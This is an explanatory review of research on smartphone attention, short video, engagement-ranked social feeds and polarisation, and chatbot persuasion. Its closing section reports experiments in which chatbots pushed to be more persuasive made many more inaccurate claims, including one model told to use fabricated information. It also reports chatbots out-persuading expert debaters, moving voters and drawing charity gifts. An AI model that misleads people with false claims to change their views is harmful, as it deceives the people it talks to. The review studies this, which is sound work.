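Phones disrupt concentration when they interrupt people. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which 2.8-second interruptions increased errors on a step-by-step task. In field experiments, people who received notifications in batches reported better attention than those who received them throughout the day. The evidence that merely seeing a silent phone distracts people is less consistent. These findings don't show that people lose the ability to concentrate once the interruptions stop.

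The best test so far is a randomised trial by Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls and texts. Half started immediately, and the other half served as the comparison group for two weeks before starting.

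To measure attention, the researchers showed participants a stream of pictures for five minutes. Participants had to press a key for cities, which made up 90% of the pictures, and hold back for mountains. Accuracy rose from 2.75 to 2.91 among those with the block and did not change significantly among those still waiting for it. The researchers compare the gain to reversing ten years of age-related decline. They report the gain as 0.24 SD, but they divided by the spread of people's changes. The usual method divides by the spread of their scores, and the reported averages and standard errors imply that it would give a similar figure of about 0.2 SD.

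This result is causal, but the trial has several weaknesses:

- Only 25.5% of participants kept the block active for at least ten of the fourteen days. The analysis included people who did not comply, which protects the comparison but probably understates what a full block would do.
- About a third dropped out before the end, and 83% had begun the study keen to use their phones less.
- Participants knew the purpose of the study. Even the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks, so expectations may have influenced people's answers. The picture test is harder to influence in this way.
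- The block removed email, maps and everything else online, so the trial cannot attribute the gain to feeds.

The paper's summary also states that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: attention, mental health or wellbeing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because between 46% and 52% of the waiting group improved on each outcome without any block. If the three outcomes varied independently, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one.

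If the gain in attention is real, it is fairly reassuring about lasting damage, since two weeks were enough to produce it.

Most research on short video is correlational. Nguyen and colleagues combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that heavier use went with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer impulse control (−0.41). The first correlation means that differences in use statistically account for about 14% of the differences in attention. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* (2025) that the findings on attention and other mental abilities came from only 14 of the studies, all conducted in China.

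Brown argues that the causation may run the other way, with people who already have poor self-control becoming compulsive viewers. Her evidence is that poorer cognition was strongly associated with emotional attachment to the apps (−0.55) but only weakly with time spent watching (−0.20). If watching damaged cognition, the damage should increase with time spent watching.

This objection is serious, but the weak link with time doesn't settle the matter. People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, and these errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. *Taming the endless scroll?* also describes a study of 822 Chinese pupils in which each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with less ability to delay gratification and with lower grades. This correlation could have the same reverse explanation, or causation could run both ways, with impulsive people watching more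 and becoming more impulsive as a result.

Experiments can rule out reverse causation, but the few on short video are small or have conflicting results. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* assigned 72 students to watch short videos, a documentary or nothing, and found preliminary signs that short videos briefly impaired students' ability to prepare to switch tasks. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study by Lin and colleagues (2024) that included both a survey and a long-term experiment. Heavier viewers in the survey had poorer sustained attention, but the experiment found no significant change in attention.

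### Whether public attention is speeding up

Researchers measure collective attention by counting how many people post about, search for or buy something, so it could move faster from one thing to the next even if every individual concentrated as well as before.

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, tracked the 50 most popular hashtags on Twitter in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags reached about the same peak as before but rose and fell more steeply, so each received less attention in total. This is the closest the study comes to showing that attention has become shallower, and it did not measure how carefully people read the tweets.

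They found similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema ticket sales and a century of phrases in books, but hardly any in visits to Wikipedia pages or citations of scientific papers. The trends in books and films began long before feeds existed, which counts against blaming feeds for the acceleration.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues offer a more general explanation, in which topics compete for a limited supply of attention. Simplified, their model is:

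growth of a topic = production rate × current volume × (1 − boredom − competition)

In the researchers' model, people imitate one another, so a popular topic grows. Boredom increases as they consume more about it, and competition increases with the volume of other topics. When the researchers raised the rates of production and consumption together, simulated topics rose and fell faster without reaching higher peaks, as on Twitter. Feeds could add to this by favouring whatever is already trending. Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022) explore this possibility in *On Online Attention Dynamics*, but their argument also rests on a model.

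A recent study challenges the assumption that topics compete. Medo and Rozanova (2026), in *Measuring the impact of hits*, examined what happens to older items when a very popular new one appears. For news, they compared the number of comments on older items in the ten minutes before and after:

slowing factor = comments after ÷ comments before

On BBC Sport, the factor was about 0.95 when nothing new appeared, because interest in old articles fades anyway. When a hit appeared, it was about 2% lower, which could easily be due to chance. Reddit's world news forum gave a similar result. In 36 years of American box office figures, a hit film reduced other films' takings by only about 5% over five weeks. Tests on simulated data suggest the method would have detected competition on the BBC site unless attention there was almost perfectly elastic, meaning people gave the site more attention when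 there was more to see.

Medo and Rozanova found no sustained effect in the Reddit data, but when the 25 biggest posts peaked, comments on all other posts fell about 40% below their earlier level. Competition may therefore still matter briefly during the largest events. Comments also come only from people motivated enough to write them, and ten minutes is short compared with the hours and days over which hashtags rise and fall.

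The study therefore weakens the proposed explanation for the acceleration but does not dispute the acceleration itself. It is also relevant to overuse, because if readers can find extra time for a big story without neglecting others on the site, they must take that time from the rest of their day. Comment counts do not measure whether they were glad to give it up.

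## Do feeds make political groups more hostile to each other?

Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement promote angry and partisan content, at least on Twitter, X and Bluesky, where outsiders have been able to check. But people can read insults aimed at the other party without becoming more hostile to it, so this doesn't show that the feeds increase hostility. Experiments that switched a platform's own algorithm on or off found no measurable change in affective polarisation. Experiments that specifically reduced hostile political posts, or added constructive ones, did change it, but only by one to three degrees on a feeling thermometer.

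### What engagement feeds promote

Hostile posts might fill a user's feed because the software favours them or because the user follows hostile accounts. To separate these causes, researchers compare the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts the user follows.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten newest from accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

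The algorithm's tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Participants reported these feelings tweet by tweet, so the changes may not have lasted. They valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but valued its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD).

An audit of X suggests where this mismatch comes from. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed generally reflected their values, while posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Users also often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up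 only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm seemed to learn disproportionately from them.

The pattern was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because X carries more right-wing posts or because Democrats argue with them more often. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But that explanation is plausible, because X's formula gives replies a large weight and X's former product chief admitted that the reply predictor had been spreading ragebait.

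Unlike the previous two research teams, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) controlled the algorithm they examined, because Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each person a feed ranked for engagement, a reverse-chronological feed, or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users.

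Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may apply to outrage alone. These increases are relative, and a small category can grow a lot while most of the feed stays unaffected. Toxic posts, for example, made up only about 6% of everything on Bluesky.

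Engagement algorithms might favour hostile posts because hostility holds attention. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three co-authors tested this in summer 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid any post or comment that at least two in ten readers would probably call toxic. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket that this group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and that an index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. For some toxic posts, they also wanted more money to read similar ones in future, which suggests they did not always like the posts that made them curious.

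Ranking by engagement can also give the most committed users extra influence over what everyone else reads. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had people click on articles in a ranked list and, if they wished, highlight what they had opened. People with extreme views highlighted more often. In the researchers' model, an article's position depends on its popularity. For readers who share a list, the formula is:

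popularity = clicks + η × highlights

Suppose 80 moderate and 20 extreme readers on the left each click on an article that matches their views, and 5% of the moderates and 30% of the extreme readers highlight it. These reader numbers and percentages are invented. If η is 0, moderate articles lead by 80 to 20. If η is 100, the highest value the researchers tested, extreme articles lead by 620 to 480. Moderate readers then find extreme articles at the top of their list and click on them more.

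When D'Ignazi and colleagues combined a strong reward for highlights with separate lists for left, centre and right, participants chose more extreme news and the two sides' choices moved further apart. The experiment measured only what people chose to read, not whether their opinions changed.

### Whether a different feed changes people

Academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. One gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from late September to late December. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Other experiments in the series limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial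 Ranking Challenge* that none of these detectably changed polarisation either.

Critics have questioned the comparison in the chronological-feed experiment because the ranked feed was unusual for part of the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study to limit false claims of voter fraud.

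The original paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency changes may explain much of the original result.

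The original researchers responded in a letter that Science published with the criticism, according to Courthouse News. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the emergency changes there. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though the company says it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works.

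The criticism weakens the finding on misinformation more than the one on polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues measured how much untrustworthy news people viewed, and they concede that their estimate could also reflect a surge in false stories around the election. The polarisation finding could still be affected, because the original researchers measured attitudes up to three months after the experiment began. The emergency changes would have narrowed the contrast between the two feeds during that period if they also made the ranked feed less hostile, but nobody has shown that they did.

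Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without the platform's help. In summer 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

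Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, even though three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Affective polarisation did not change in either half.

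The content of the feeds fits this result. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift in opinion, although the sample was too small to be sure.

In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed affected people's beliefs about others more than their own positions. Participants using it thought their political group disliked the other party more, particularly after the election. But their positions on six issues, including abortion and gun control, did not become detectably more extreme, with an estimated difference of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Compared with people using the chronological feed, they also thought others were less accepting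 of toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests that participants saw toxic posts start fights and concluded that others disapproved.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only exposure to the posts they considered most likely to cause hostility. They recruited 1,256 X users whose feeds were at least 5% political content. A browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one randomly chosen group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own comparison group.

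People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are imprecise, but a fluke is less likely because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

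People asked in the feed how they felt also reported being about five points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer flagged posts. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the extra warmth lasted.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects hold up over several months. Stray and colleagues altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used these sites on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample of 9,386 people included a comparison group, and everyone else received one of five new rankings:

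- The first moved constructive posts up.
- The second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both parties would value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmth toward their own. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, which measures only warmth toward the other party. General trust in other people rose slightly, but the researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy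 for the other side.

One reason to be cautious about such a small effect is that polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. The researchers report that its result passed the usual 5% test of significance, but if the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still pass that test about 40% of the time. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also acknowledges that survey questions in the feed showed no effect. However, the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, as did the result from Piccardi and colleagues.

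| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta studies, 2020 | Chronological order replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No detectable change in attitudes or polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | Seven weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative, polarisation unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | Seven weeks | No detectable change in views or polarisation |
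| Brady and colleagues | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order on Bluesky | Eight weeks | Own side seemed more hostile, positions no more extreme |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts on X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political posts on X | One week | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
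| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings favouring constructive posts or news on Facebook, Reddit and X | Six months | Gap in warmth between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from how precisely each experiment could measure polarisation. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, their index of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by an estimated −0.004 SD, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an increase of 0.027 SD, the amount by which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered polarisation, but it would very likely have detected a change of 0.1 SD.

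#### Lasting changes in whom people follow

Switching X's algorithm on changed people's policy views, but switching it off did not, and precision can't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, that the algorithm changes whom people follow, is persuasive. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 SD). Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

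This could also explain the null result at Meta, where people who moved to a chronological feed kept their existing friends and pages. It would also help explain why people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, since they lost the accounts they followed as well as the feed. Solomon Messing makes the related point in a letter to Science that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people form.

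One limit of this explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control over what they see. The asymmetry did remain after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics. The explanation also covers only policy views, since people who switched the algorithm on followed more activists but did not become more hostile to the other party.

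#### Blunt and targeted changes

Switching to a chronological feed changes nearly everything at once. On X, the algorithm raised the share of political posts only from 46.5% to 50.2%, but it also added entertainment and cut news. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. These other changes could mask any benefit from removing angry posts. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91% and left most other posts alone.

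This is probably a large part of the answer, but two results don't fully fit it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the largest estimated reduction in polarisation (0.044 SD) came from adding news, which did not target hostile posts. In the Piccardi experiment, inserting about 11 flagged posts a day had roughly as large an effect as moving 85 down. If each hostile post had the same effect, moving down 85 should have had a larger effect than inserting 11. One possible reason is that the inserted posts always matched the reader's politics, while the posts moved down came from both sides. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

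#### Platform and duration

Platforms differ in how much hostile content there is to remove. In the Piccardi experiment, politics and social issues made up 32% of what people saw. Someone whose Facebook feed is mainly family photographs has much less to gain from the same treatment. Gauthier and colleagues point out that X's owner and user base may also matter. Stray and colleagues changed three platforms at once, so they can't tell which one was responsible for the change in attitudes. A clean test would make the same change separately on each platform.

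The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results. One week of reranking had at least as large an effect on the feeling thermometer as six months of it, and three months without Meta's algorithm had no effect that the researchers could detect. Hostility may respond quickly to a change in the feed and then level off, since a steady build-up should have produced larger effects in the longer experiments. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for users to settle into the new feeds.

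#### Effects that need everyone's feed to change

Like other field experiments, these miss any effect that reaches both the treatment and control groups. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, people who write angry posts for attention would have less reason to do so. Milli and colleagues note that audits have the same problem. If users have already learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the chronological feed also contains more hostility than it otherwise would, so comparing the two feeds understates the algorithm's influence.

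The evidence for such wider effects is mixed. In the toxic-content experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic, which suggests that a reduction in toxicity would spread. But on Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. That seems likely, but no one has measured how much larger the effect would be.

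Feeds also do not account for most of the hostility between American parties. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, and much of that rise came before ranked feeds existed. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. The experiments are consistent with this view, but suggest that feeds can slightly reduce or increase existing hostility.

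### What reranking could do and what it would cost

The 1.5-degree reduction in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge equals about two and a half years of that rise. Other ways of reducing hostility, such as a single conversation or a short video, reduce it more, by about 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects fade. A platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to all its users.

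Platforms can rerank feeds without losing much of users' time. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why time on X rose. These figures cover only computers, and most people use social media on phones, so the loss in everyday use could be larger. Hiding toxic posts outright had a larger effect in the earlier experiment, reducing users' time on Facebook by about 9%, possibly because hiding a post leaves less to read, while reranking puts something else in its place.

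Other evidence that these feed changes don't reduce engagement is weaker than it looks. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. A drop of that size would matter to a platform, but the study was too small to tell whether it was real. On Bluesky, people who received the feed that limited extreme users enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed, and they logged in about as often. But the study required everyone to log in twice a day, so the similar login rates are weak evidence that people would have kept using the platform without that rule.

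The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down looks the most promising. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without detectably worsening user experience, although the study was too small to show that it was better than the others.

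A platform could instead rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each person valued most from the set collected for that person. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing fewer tweets from the other side.

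Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that reranks feeds by users' stated values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that Epstein sees a similar risk of feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

Any targeted ranking also requires someone to decide which posts are harmful. Brady and colleagues list posts that a widely used classifier labelled as both constructive and outraged. In one, the writer argues that abortion policy should reflect medical reality and expresses anger at politicians who ignore it. People who object to an injustice often sound angry, and a ranking that demotes outrage would demote posts like this one.

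The researchers' own design for Bluesky partly avoids this by reducing the reach of accounts that post unusually often. But in the pools of posts it drew on, those accounts also posted more constructive content on average than others did, so the redesigned feed had slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed.

Competition may discourage platforms from acting even if they would lose little by it. In the toxic-content experiment, people made up for some of their lost time on Facebook, X and YouTube by using other social media, such as Reddit. A company that is alone in reducing toxic content may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals. Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 showed that a large platform can alter its ranking quickly. Some employees say the company later withdrew the changes for the sake of growth, according to internal documents and interviews that Bagchi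 and colleagues cite.

Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds. This doesn't require a company's consent, but the people who choose a calmer feed are unlikely to be the ones who post most of the abuse.

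## What makes chatbots persuasive?

Chatbots change people's political opinions mainly by making many relevant claims very quickly. In text conversations they are now more persuasive than champion debaters, but their lead disappears when researchers slow them down and shorten their messages. Giving them personal information about the user makes them only slightly more persuasive. The claims don't have to be true to change opinions, and most of the effect fades within months.

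### How the standard experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments with the same basic design:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement about a policy, such as one on housing or immigration, from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one that chats about something neutral.
3. The two exchange messages for roughly ten minutes.
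4. Participants rate the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the second ratings of the two groups, allowing for any differences in the first.

People may change their answers simply because they are asked twice, so the neutral chat serves as a comparison. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 and the neutral group at 52. The effect is then 10 points, not 12.

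### Which levers matter most

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several methods of making a chatbot more persuasive in their 2025 experiments on 707 political statements. The last column of the table shows the chatbot's effect on opinion without each method.

| Change | Points gained | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
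| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, added to leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The benefit of size is clearest among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each company refines by its own methods. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

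One kind of persuasion training had open models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, but it did not make them more persuasive.

The successful changes all increased information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

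The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

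The falsehoods may be a by-product of trying to make more claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot short of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". To test whether lying itself helped, the researchers told one large open model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a gain in persuasiveness.

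### Voters in three countries

Lin, Rand and colleagues applied the same method to candidates in their voter experiments. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the other person's views. Besides the American study, they recruited about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections.

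Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her, while chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Rand estimated that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

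One plausible reason for the difference is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot had little to add. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. The largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, a subject on which many voters probably had no firm view. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

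Here too, chatbots were less persuasive when they argued without evidence. In all three countries, they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know" even when the models have instructions to be truthful.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Until recently, chatbots seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

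That average is weak evidence about how persuasive current chatbots are. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve, people read a single message, so the AI could not answer objections or add claims. Results also varied widely between studies.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, 59.9% of the time. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the persuader argued for a wrong answer and about 3 when the persuader argued for the right one.

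The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The AI models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to use information to argue their case.

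The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000, plus bonuses for every conversation.

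| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

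The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They went on to write longer messages with more claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance. (The AI's lead of 4.1 is over the coached debaters in their own round. On the same basis, its lead before coaching was 6.0, while the 4.6 in the table pools several rounds.)

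Even the best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

For the last experiment in the series, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a neutral chatbot, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chatbot, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

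This result is impressive, but the stakes were low and the canvassers had to type. The researchers acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, or when they already know the other person.

### Why speed and length matter

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

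Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' conversations with the slowed AI lasted about as many turns as those with the normal one, so boredom doesn't explain the result.

The test makes it unlikely that the AI won by understanding people better or choosing better arguments, since those advantages should have at least partly remained when messages were short. It seems to have won because it could say more in the time available.

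The restriction changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more, or whether the claims in the messages mattered more than either. Other evidence suggests that the claims mattered more. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness and predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

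The explanation is not quite complete, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies they made only four or five. They still did as well as an AI that made 12. Each human claim may therefore be more persuasive than each AI claim, even if humans can't make enough of them to win. A cleaner test would keep the AI's messages long and fast but vary how many claims they contained.

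Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to make people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

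The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but gained signatures mostly from those who already did. This fits the familiar political distinction between winning people over and getting supporters to turn out. It also means the speed test may not explain the AI's success at fundraising, where the researchers did not try a slowed AI.

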